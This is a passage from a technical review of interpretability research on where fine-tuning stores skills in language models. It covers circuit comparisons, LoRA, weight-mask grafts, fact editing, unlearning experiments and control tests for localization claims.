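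Patching succeeded in 64% of cases at the entity's name, 40% at the final token and 14% at random positions. The most useful vectors came from early or late layers and had to be patched into middle layers, which suggests that the models had stored the facts where multi-step reasoning did not reach them. Dai and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning with an extra loss that pulled the entity's middle-layer vector towards its late-layer one. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models, while recall of the facts stayed the same. Their patches show that a model can store a fact where the computation that needs it cannot use it, which a weight swap scored on direct recall would miss. The patches do not identify the weights that store the fact.

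## How circuits change when a model is fine-tuned

The weights that change during fine-tuning do not show whether a model learned a new way to do a task or improved an existing one. Researchers can investigate this by finding the task's circuit in both the pretrained and fine-tuned models and comparing the two. The answer seems to depend largely on how well the pretrained model could already do the task.

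### The same heads, with better results

Prakash and colleagues made this comparison on the task of tracking which object is in which box. They first looked for the heads Llama-7B uses. For each prompt, they wrote a noisy version with different labels, objects and question. They then replaced the activations along one path between heads with those from the noisy version and measured how much the model's score for the right answer fell. Working backwards from the output, they collected 90 heads and dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. Some of these are the same head counted at several tokens. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads in total.

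For the prompt "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q … Box F contains the", the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. Five heads at the first "F" collect information about that part of the text.
2. Twenty heads at the second "F" use it to work out the position of the right object.
3. Seven heads carry this position to the last token.
4. Forty heads at the last token attend to the word in that position, "apple", and copy it.

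The researchers tested whether the middle steps carry a position by patching activations from a prompt that asked about its third box into one that asked about its first. The model then tended to name the third object in the prompt that received the patch.

They next tested the circuit in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was trained on user conversations, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on the same arithmetic problems. FLoat's training could change every weight, but Goat's used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained matrix and trains two narrow matrices whose product is the weight change, ΔW = BA. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, rank 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

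The next table gives each model's accuracy in percent, with faithfulness in brackets. For the circuit columns, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average and kept all the MLP layers.

| Model | Full model | 72 heads found in Llama-7B | 175 heads found in Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 (1.00) | 77 (1.17) |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 (0.97) | 76 (1.13) |
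| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 (0.89) | 81 (0.99) |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 (0.88) | 79 (0.96) |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the old heads still matter after fine-tuning. But the pretrained model's ability inflates the faithfulness scores, as it did for the RoBERTa grafts. The 72 heads score 66% in Llama and 73% in Goat, so they account for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained. Vicuna gained just one point, so its faithfulness score of 0.97 is weak evidence about how a model acquires a skill.

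When Prakash and colleagues repeated the circuit search in the fine-tuned models Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each. Of the 72 heads in the Llama circuit, 54 had the same role in Goat's circuit, whereas random groups of heads of the same sizes would share about four. They concluded that fine-tuning kept the old mechanism and added heads to it.

The difference in circuit size may partly reflect the researchers' choices. Path patching ranks heads but provides no cut-off, so they chose how many to start with, using 90 for Llama and 200 for each of the two tuned models. In the last column of the table, Goat's 175 heads score 77% in Llama with Llama's own weights, 11 points higher than the full Llama model. At least some of the "added" heads could therefore already do the task before fine-tuning.

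Prakash and colleagues suspect that averaging the outputs of Llama's other heads helps because some of those heads push the model away from the right answer. In Goat, averaging the same heads lowers performance by a point. Fine-tuning may therefore have improved the model partly by stopping heads outside the circuit from interfering, which a comparison of the two circuits alone would not show.

### Which step improved

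To find which step fine-tuning had improved, Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching, copying the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama to the full accuracy of the tuned models, and copying those of the heads that carry the position also helped a lot. They concluded that the tuned models send better position information and fetch the object more reliably.

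This result shows where in the computation the improvement appears, but not which weights changed. The fetching heads come last in the circuit, so patching them also copies every improvement made earlier. The gain from the position-carrying heads shows that part of the improvement was present before the last step. Swapping the weights of each group of heads would show which heads had changed, but the study did not do this.

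### Tasks that the pretrained model fails

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies used tasks the pretrained model could already do, or trained on general data instead of the task itself. They chose five kinds of mathematics problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved 10% to 47% of the problems, depending on the task and the size of the numbers. Full fine-tuning raised the scores to between 64% and 100%.

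The researchers trained the model with LoRA, saved it at intervals, and used gradient-based edge scores (EAP-IG) to find a circuit with 5% of the edges at each checkpoint. To measure how much the circuits changed, they used

change rate = (1/n) · Σ_t (items that changed between checkpoints t and t+1) / (items in the first circuit)

where the items are either edges or nodes, which here means whole heads and MLP layers. On the three tasks they highlighted, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle ones, and the earliest layers hardly changed. Circuits changed less and less as accuracy levelled off. Edges also changed more than nodes in two larger models, in full fine-tuning and in two other methods that train few weights. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly rewires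 existing components.

The ratio of edge changes to node changes is weaker evidence for rewiring than it seems, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. Suppose every node has two edges and training replaces 30% of all edges at random. A node drops out only if it loses both, which happens 9% of the time, so edges would change about three times as much as nodes even if rewiring played no special role. Some of the edge changes may also be noise, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on fresh samples can return quite different edges for the same model. Wang and colleagues measured how much a circuit changes when they alter the examples, but did not subtract this from the change rate.

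### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of task probably explains much of the difference. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B could already solve two-thirds of the box problems, so it had a working mechanism to improve. Its arithmetic training contained no boxes, so its improvement on those problems was a side effect. Pythia-1.4B usually failed its tasks before fine-tuning, and its training used the same kinds of problem as the test, though not the same examples. Large circuit changes are more likely in Pythia's case.

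The circuits found before fine-tuning also do different things. EAP-IG circuits were more than 77% faithful even before Pythia was fine-tuned, but faithfulness compares a circuit with the model's own output, and most of that output was wrong. Comparing Pythia's circuits before and after fine-tuning therefore shows how the model gets answers wrong and how it later gets them right. In the boxes task, the mechanisms before and after fine-tuning both mostly work.

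The studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues compared lists of heads and checked that the groups were connected in the same way, but did not compare individual edges between the models. Wang and colleagues also found that most nodes stayed in place. The two studies therefore agree reasonably well on components and disagree mainly about connections, which only Wang and colleagues compared in detail.

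### A wrapper over an intact ability

The best way to test whether prior ability matters is to control what the model learns in pretraining. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small transformers that count letters. They compiled some of the models with Tracr, so they knew exactly how these models counted. They trained others, with about 3 million weights, to count using strings generated by a formal grammar.

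In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained a model to count the letter a, with only 0.1% of its counting questions about b, and then fine-tuned it to count b. They could plant a shortcut in the fine-tuning strings by making b always occur exactly once more than a, so that a model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one. The table shows accuracy on b after 10,000 steps, first on test strings where the shortcut works and then on strings where it doesn't.

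| Fine-tuning strings with the shortcut | Lower learning rate: works / doesn't | Ten times higher rate: works / doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.2 / 51.8 | 79.7 / 99.8 |
| 50% | 87.5 / 23.7 | 99.7 / 98.1 |
| 80% | 99.7 / 8.9 | 99.7 / 85.7 |
| 100% | 99.9 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 |

When every training string contained the shortcut, the models answered correctly on all test strings that had it and on none that lacked it, so they had not learned to count b. At the lower rate, the result was nearly the same with the shortcut in only 80% of the strings. But when 30% of the pretraining questions had been about b, that same training left the model almost 100% accurate on strings without the shortcut.

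Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper: a localized change that turns the output of an old ability into the new answer. To find it, they asked which weights stood in the way of counting a. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about

−w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on the old task, so removing weights with a large positive w · ∂L/∂w should bring the old ability back. In the models with a wrapper, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and destroyed the apparent ability to count b. In a compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a by more than 60 points, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the shortcut.

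The search picks the weights whose removal should help with counting a's, so some improvement is to be expected. But removing them would not have helped so much if fine-tuning had erased the ability to count. Simple classifiers could also still predict the number of a's from the fine-tuned models' activations. When the researchers retrained the models to count a's, those with a wrapper took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned the task.

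Fine-tuning can also change a model's mechanism instead of adding a wrapper. At a high learning rate, training changed the compiled model's attention so much that gentle retraining could not recover the old ability. In a compiled model trained at a moderate rate without the shortcut, the heads learned to attend to b.

A test on a more realistic model gave similar but noisier results. Jain and colleagues trained 91-million-weight models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. When asked for twists, one of these models wrote them in 12% of stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% of stories and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the shares were 75% and 81%. Almost all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of a sixteenth, so each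 probably comes from very few stories. The loss on twist stories is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the control.

### When a sparse mask finds only a switch

The counting models show how a weight mask could be sparse, sufficient and still miss the mechanism. Suppose attention heads compute n_a, the number of a's, and the model outputs

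y = n_a + c

where c is a bias. Fine-tuning on the shortcut changes c from 0 to 1 and nothing else. Grafting this one weight into the pretrained model transfers the whole skill, and resetting it in the fine-tuned model removes the skill, so the mask passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity. Activation patching between two strings with different numbers of a's would instead find the counting heads. It would miss c, as it misses any change to a bias. The mask and the circuit have nothing in common, yet both are correct.

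If the model learns to count b properly, fine-tuning must change the weights that determine which letters the heads attend to. Those weights belong to the heads that do the counting, so a mask should overlap with the circuit.

A researcher therefore can't tell from the size of a mask which of the two they have found. The best test is a new kind of input. A graft of c fails when the number of b's is no longer one more than the number of a's, while a graft of the real counting weights keeps working. Resetting the selected weights also helps. If an old ability returns intact, that suggests the weights were redirecting it.

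The 0.01% grafts in RoBERTa fit either reading. They worked only when surrounded by pretrained weights, as a switch would. But the QNLI graft did better than the fully fine-tuned model on unfamiliar sentence pairs, which a narrow shortcut probably wouldn't do. Evidence from larger models is also mixed. The early-layer weights that Gupta and colleagues copied into a base model seemed to let existing heads work on chat prompts, which is more like a switch than a new mechanism.

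### Choosing weights to train from a circuit

If a circuit shows where a model performs a task, it might also show which weights to train. Wang and colleagues tested this with CircuitLoRA. They compared the circuits before and after ordinary fine-tuning, picked the five of Pythia's 24 layers whose edges had changed most, and trained again from the start with rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere. One control used rank 16 everywhere, which trains slightly more weights than CircuitLoRA. Another gave the higher rank to five random layers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

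| Task | Before training | Rank 16 everywhere | Extra rank in random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Sequences | 15.7 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.46% over standard LoRA, which matches the average difference in percentage points across these five tasks and four other number ranges for addition and subtraction. The average advantage over random layers was larger, about 4 points. That is some of the best evidence that a circuit found from activations can be used to find where weight changes are useful, though only at the level of whole layers.

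Some of CircuitLoRA's gain over standard LoRA may come from its higher learning rates, which it used in the chosen layers on most tasks. On sequences, where it gained most, the rate was double that of the LoRA runs.

The researchers also tried a two-step task with problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, on which Pythia scored 0.9%. Choosing layers from the combined circuits of the two separate operations gave 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% using random layers. So circuits for simpler tasks can partly substitute for the circuit of a harder one. But the method still needs circuits from fine-tuned models, and a researcher who is about to fine-tune a model usually has only the circuit from before fine-tuning.

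### Whether the old circuit is still the right one

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether that earlier circuit is a good guide. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a target task while also training them to keep their ability to answer school science questions. The target tasks included arithmetic, logic, sentiment and pronouns. They repeatedly searched for the target task's circuit during training and measured how far it had moved:

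circuit distance = Σ_edges |I_after − I_before|

where I is the effect on the output of patching one edge. Their nodes are weight matrices, so each head contributes four (query, key, value and output) and each MLP layer two.

The circuits moved on every task, and attention edges generally moved more than MLP edges. For Mistral on a pattern-copying task, the distances were 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ for MLPs. On two sets of factual questions, they were 1.15 to 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.41 to 0.46 × 10⁻⁵ for MLPs. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that skills, which depend more on attention, move more during training than stored knowledge does.

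Mistral's circuits changed after fine-tuning even on examples it already answered correctly. The researchers selected 500 such examples for each of three tasks, and the attention distances between the circuits before and after fine-tuning were 0.80 to 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks the model did badly at first. However, accuracy on the selected examples fell by 3 to 7 points, so training did disturb the behaviour. It is also unclear how much of the distance is noise, because the study did not report the distance between two searches on an unchanged model, and attention circuits from two samples of the same data were often only moderately similar, with rank correlations of about 0.45 to 0.85.

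Chen and colleagues tested whether the pre-training circuit helps to choose which weights to train. They trained only the 800 matrices in that circuit, about a fifth of the total, and froze the rest. On arithmetic this did better than training every weight, but no better than training 800 random matrices with the same proportions of attention and MLP. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights, whichever they were. Larger selections did not help much. With 500 to 4,000 matrices, arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for the circuit and between 72% and 75% for random choices. Chen and colleagues report the best overall results at 3,000 to 3,500 matrices, but that is nearly 80% of the model, too much to count as localization.

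When a study trains only selected components, as *Constructive Circuit Amplification* does, an improvement doesn't show that the selection was right unless training randomly chosen components of the same number and kind works less well.

The old circuit was slightly more useful for knowledge. When the researchers trained Mistral to forget hazardous biology, the circuit-based choice beat the random one by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 points on retaining other abilities. For forgetting the pattern-copying skill, the differences were 0.3 and 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues argue that this explains why localization has looked successful in work on editing and removing facts. The results fit their argument, but the gaps are small and each comparison uses only one dataset.

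Finally, they fully fine-tuned the model, found the circuit in the result, then returned to the original model and trained only the matrices in that circuit. For arithmetic, this worked better than training the matrices in the original circuit, both on the target task and on the science questions. CircuitLoRA, which also uses a circuit found after training, beat its random control. So a circuit can indicate which weights need to change if it is found after fine-tuning.

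Chen and colleagues hope that gradients in the pretrained model can predict the fine-tuned model's circuit. On arithmetic, the circuit found with edge attribution patching changed less during training than the one from Edge Pruning (1.27 against 1.55), but the resulting accuracies were almost the same (73% and 74%). None of this is an obstacle to explaining a finished model, because its fine-tuned circuit is already available.

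## Does a successful mask or edit show where a skill is stored?

Chen and colleagues' random matrices, which matched a circuit on arithmetic, illustrate a general problem. An intervention can succeed without its location being special. A researcher who has found a mask or an edit that works might be making any of these claims:

- The selected weights are sufficient, so grafting them into the pretrained model restores the skill.
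- Training stored the skill there, so the fine-tuned model relies on what training wrote into those weights.
- Those weights are the best place to intervene, for instance to remove the skill or strengthen it.

Each claim can be true when the others are false. If two weights have the same function, either one is enough to perform the skill, even though training stored it in both. Training RoBERTa's biases worked well for learning a new task, but grafting the biases from a fully fine-tuned model showed that full fine-tuning had stored little of the task in them.

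### Editing a fact in the wrong layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a model holds a fact helps to change it. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The researcher then restores the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measures how much of the answer's probability p comes back:

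tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

The edits mostly used ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If an edit raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.90, the score is 0.89/0.99 ≈ 0.90.

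Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, at nine of its 28 layers. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the rewrite score should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

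These percentages exaggerate the case a little. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves tracing little to explain. A wider set of experiments, covering three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, is more convincing. Layer choice explained only 58.5% of the variance on average in these experiments, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal imitated the tracing experiment itself, by training the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

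Their explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override information written by others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights. Causal tracing measures which activations carry a fact, while editing measures which weights can change the answer, so these results don't show that causal tracing is wrong. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests of unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. They also rejected the assumption that identifying the right weights makes removal work.

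### Optimized edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started from a case in which location seemed to matter a lot. Earlier work had found the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each head's output made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch tried the same method on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and it worked far worse (p ≈ 10⁻⁸).

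But the fixed vectors came from the same activations that had selected the heads, so they might have been poor edits for other heads. The researchers therefore trained the best edit they could find for each location:

1. They turned a set of questions with true and false answers into pairs, and used a loss that raises the probability of the true answer relative to the false one.
2. They trained a rank-one change to each layer's output projection, which adds a learned vector to the residual stream with a strength that depends on the input.
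3. They restricted the vector so that it could only come from the chosen heads.

Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output projections of the whole model, but editing the random heads often worked just as well. The researchers then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five matched the whole-model result. None of the five had stood out in the search for heads that distinguish true from false answers. At that rate, about 200 heads in the model would do as well, though 24 is a small sample.

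The edit writes to only one head, but the formula for its strength uses the outputs of every head in the layer, so it could use information from all 32 heads. The selected heads also kept a small advantage when the researchers scored the model's probabilities for ready-made answers instead of the answers it wrote. The study covers one model and one behaviour, but it is a clear counterexample to the claim that a successful edit shows where a skill is stored, because a constrained edit worked almost perfectly at a location that had no special connection with truthfulness.

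### What this implies for a learned mask

A grafting mask can only choose between a weight's pretrained and fine-tuned values, whereas these edits can set new ones. A successful sparse graft is therefore better evidence about what training did than a successful edit.

The search can still choose among about 2^125,000 sets of 8,500 weights from the 85 million, so describing one choice takes about 125,000 bits. The labels for a two-class task with 4,096 training examples per class take only 8,192 bits. In principle, the mask could encode the answer to every training example, so a graft has to be scored on examples outside the training set, as Panigrahi and colleagues did.

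Comparing a learned mask with a random mask of the same size is useful but too weak a test, because only the learned mask has been optimized. Wang and Veitch's result suggests a stricter test, which is to run the same search on a random subset of the weights, or on all the weights except those already selected. If the new mask works just as well, the original mask was sufficient but its location was not special.

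### Learned effects larger than the whole

Optimization can also exaggerate how much a selected part contributes. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that learn one direction in a model's activations and patch only that direction from one input to another. These patches often change the output more than patching the entire activation does.

Suppose switching inputs changes an activation by Δ, and w is the gradient of the output score. For small changes, patching the whole activation has the effect wᵀΔ. Patching only a direction d of length one has the effect

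(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to wᵀΔ. One direction can exceed the total only if the others have a negative combined effect. For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole patch has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole patch because patching along it also changes the second coordinate, which the change of input did not affect.

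Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as switching the input. When the training loss rewarded the new answer without limit, the learned direction had 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect (the range of medians across 14 models). When the loss targeted the effect of switching the input, the direction's effect was typically within 3% of that target. Inside six small models, directions trained with the unlimited reward had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. They also had an effect at 4,300 locations where patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, although most of these effects were small.

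The same reasoning applies to a graft, whose first-order gain is the sum of the selected weights' scores. Suppose three weight changes contribute 3, 2 and −1. Full fine-tuning gains 4, but a mask that leaves out the harmful change gains 5. The search has then produced a better model instead of an explanation of the fine-tuned one. This may partly explain why Kumon and Yanaka's subnetwork outperformed its full model. The full weight change is the natural reference for any graft, and a search trained to match the fine-tuned model's outputs is not rewarded for exceeding its performance.

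### Unlearning when the storage site is known

In an ordinary model, we have no independent record of where training stored something. If we treated one localization method's answer as the truth, we would only measure whether other methods agree with it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this circularity in *LACUNA* by choosing the storage site before training.

They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a separate, random 5% of the weights that could store details. Training examples about people in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change every weight. General ability stayed about the same, and the models learned many of the details.

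The researchers then used unlearning methods to remove the details of three groups while keeping the others. They scored every weight by how it had changed and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the storage site scores higher than one from outside it. A method that ignored the site would get 0.5.

For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, removed the details almost as well as an "oracle" that was given their location. SimNPO's AUC was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle, which was expected to score high because it could change only the right weights. So an edit can remove nearly all of the target behaviour while its weight changes show almost nothing about where the information was.

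The location mattered more when the researchers tried to recover the deleted details. They fine-tuned each model on other people's details, asked it about 100 supposedly forgotten people, and counted those whose email address appeared at least once in 200 attempts. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was equally resistant for numerical details such as phone numbers. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so its advantage may not come entirely from knowing the location.

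Precise removal could plausibly last longer because of which components it edits. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it from the residual stream. An edit to the extraction stage might leave the fact in the stream, where a different prompt could still elicit it, and an ordinary accuracy test would not detect this.

### The storage site may not be the best place to intervene

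Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, separated locating a fact from removing it. They added invented facts to Qwen2.5-7B by a known route, either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter. Their locator identified the route with an AUC of 0.981 and was right on 17 of 18 pairs of facts.

They then tried to remove 36 facts through each route, with the same loss, data, number of steps and roughly 6 million trainable weights. They scored each result by how much the model forgot, minus the damage to other abilities. The storage route was better for only 17 of the 36 facts. LoRA was better for 35.

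The 17 matches out of 36 are weak evidence about whether storage sites are good places to edit. If each route stored half of the facts, as the 18 pairs suggest, a LoRA that wins 35 times can match the storage site only 17 or 19 times. The result shows that LoRA was the better tool almost regardless of where the fact was stored, perhaps because it is easier to optimize. It doesn't show that storage sites are generally bad places to edit, but it does show that a storage score alone, even a nearly perfect one, isn't enough to choose where to intervene.

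The best site for an edit also depends on the editing method. Qian and colleagues compared ten rules for choosing which weights to train on the LACUNA models. The rule that ranked first with one unlearning loss ranked eighth with another. On a separate benchmark of invented facts, random selection ranked third with both losses, ahead of the rule based on storage. On the LACUNA models, random selection ranked ninth with one loss and last with the other. The choice of benchmark can therefore change whether a localization method looks useful.

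For choosing an intervention, trying a small one first may be more useful than knowing the location. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) describes predicting how activation edits of different strengths will affect a model. The strongest predictor was the model's response to a weak trial edit, and knowing the location added little.

### Resetting a weight change or keeping only that change

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can suggest opposite conclusions about the same weight change, even when training stored something useful there. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) demonstrated this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned its last six image-processing blocks on four kinds of image, and repeated the flower task with a smaller CLIP model.

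They tested two sets of weights: the value and output matrices of the attention layers, and the matrices of the MLP layers. For each set, they reset only its weight changes in one test and kept only its changes in another. The table gives the share of the accuracy gain that each set recovered alone and the accuracy lost from resetting only that set.

| Images | Gain from fine-tuning | Attention changes alone | MLP changes alone | Loss from resetting attention | Loss from resetting MLP |
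|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 85 points | 81% | 99% | 0.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Flowers | 20 points | 55% | 86% | 1.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Satellite images | 51 points | 87% | 96% | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Aircraft | 43 points | 43% | 68% | 6.1 points | 12.7 points |
| Flowers, smaller model | 28 points | 44% | 81% | 3.0 points | 12.4 points |

Resetting the attention changes did not reduce accuracy on charts, but training had still stored something useful there, because those changes alone recovered 81% of the gain. The MLP changes alone recovered nearly all of it, so the effects of the two sets largely overlap. A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test could have concluded that the skill was stored in either one.

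The accuracy figures also leave out a real loss. Resetting the attention changes on charts lowered the average gap between the right answer's score and its closest rival's from 7.58 to 6.06, although the model was still right. A test of necessity should therefore include a continuous score as well as accuracy.

The choice of weights mattered in this study. Liao and colleagues compared the attention changes with ten random selections of the same number of weight changes in each layer. The attention changes recovered 75% of the improvement in loss on charts, compared with 55 to 56% for the random selections, and 50% compared with 28% on aircraft images. They recovered more in all five settings. However, the researchers matched the number of weights but not the size of their changes, so the attention weights may have had an advantage because they had moved further.

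### Improving mathematics through located components

Located components can be a good place to train. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that steer it towards correct solutions to school mathematics problems, then trained only those parts.

For each problem, they generated one correct and one incorrect solution. They fed the model longer and longer beginnings of one solution and let it finish each time, until a single extra token flipped the final answer from right to wrong, or the reverse. At that point they learned a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons. The mask doubled the output of the selected components, and they trained it to raise the score of the token that led to the right answer, with a sparsity penalty to keep the selection small. Finally, they ran 50 steps of gradient descent on the selected components alone.

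The table gives percent accuracy on 2,000 test problems, averaged over three seeds for the middle two methods. The control in the fourth column used the same training data but could change any component. LoRA used complete solutions to the training problems.

| Model | Before | Selected components trained | Any component trained | LoRA | Components selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 0.17% |
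| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 | 0.25% |

Training less than 2% of the components produced nearly the same gains as allowing changes anywhere. This is good evidence that a small set of components can support the improvement, but much weaker evidence that these are the best ones to train, because the mask made little difference to accuracy. Finding the right token seems to have mattered more. When the researchers used a simpler rule, taking the first token where the two solutions differed, the masked models did 1.8 to 8.5 points worse.

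A mask might still help to protect other abilities. With the simpler rule, Gemma-2-9B's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.0 points when training could change any component and by 0.4 points when it could change only the selected ones. With the better rule, neither version did much damage. Prakash and colleagues didn't report training the same number of random components, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the chosen location and how much from changing less. CircuitLoRA had such a control, and its advantage over random layers is better evidence that location helped.

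### Controls for a localization claim

The most important control is a random site with the same number of weights in each layer, in the same kinds of matrix, and with changes of about the same size. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for activations. The researchers chose random neurons to match the count in every layer and shifted each one by as many standard deviations as its counterpart. The random edits damaged the target language and other languages equally, by 0.013, while the edits to the selected neurons damaged other languages by only 0.006. The random site should also get the same optimization as the selected one, since Wang and Veitch's random heads looked useless until the researchers optimized them too.

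The fine-tuning run, the mask search and the choice of random sites all involve chance, so each needs several seeds. Repeating only the mask search shows whether the search is stable on one model, but not whether another fine-tuning run would put the skill in the same place. In one of Qian and colleagues' comparisons, their method led the closest competing method by 0.014 on average, but trailed it by 0.861 when they reran the experiment with new seeds.

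A successful graft tests whether the weights are sufficient for a skill, but a claim about storage also needs a test of necessity, which a researcher can do by resetting the same weights in the fine-tuned model. Testing one region at a time can miss effects that depend on several regions together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) restricted an intervention on a 7-billion-weight model to each third of its layers in turn. The gains were 43.7, 4.3 and 0.5 points, but applying the intervention to all layers gained 89.3.

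Finally, the selection should be tested on tasks and inputs that the search never used. New examples of the same kind can reveal memorization, but they are not enough to expose a shortcut. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, learned directions still had exaggerated effects on held-out examples. The graft that only adds one to the number of a's would also pass such a test. Unrelated tasks can show whether the selected weights support many skills. If resetting them damages all tasks equally, the model needs those weights in general, and the claim that they carry this skill specifically fails.

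## Splitting weights into parts that show what they compute

A weight mask can pass every control for a localization claim without showing how the selected weights produce the skill. For example, a researcher might know that resetting 8,500 weights removes a model's ability to judge film reviews, but not which properties of a review those weights respond to. Some researchers try to explain what weights compute by splitting an ordinary model's weight matrices into parts with recognizable functions. Others train models with so few non-zero weights that people can follow them one at a time.

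### Why a list of weights explains little

A mask selects the same weights whether the input is a film review, an arithmetic problem or a line of code, although the model computes different things on each. It also doesn't show which variables those weights compute, because a weight multiplies one coordinate of a vector and adds the result to a coordinate of another, and neither coordinate has to represent anything in the text. Circuit probing avoids the second problem only because the researcher chooses the variable before the search.

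A function may also depend on a direction that no single weight matches. Suppose a 2-by-2 matrix has the value 2 in two of its four entries, and its only inputs are the vectors (1, 1) for singular subjects and (1, −1) for plural ones. The table shows two ways to split the matrix into parts.

| Part | Top row; bottom row | Output for singular | Output for plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 2, 0; 0, 2 | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
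| Top-left weight | 2, 0; 0, 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Bottom-right weight | 0, 0; 0, 2 | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Part A | 1, 1; 1, 1 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Part B | 1, −1; −1, 1 | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

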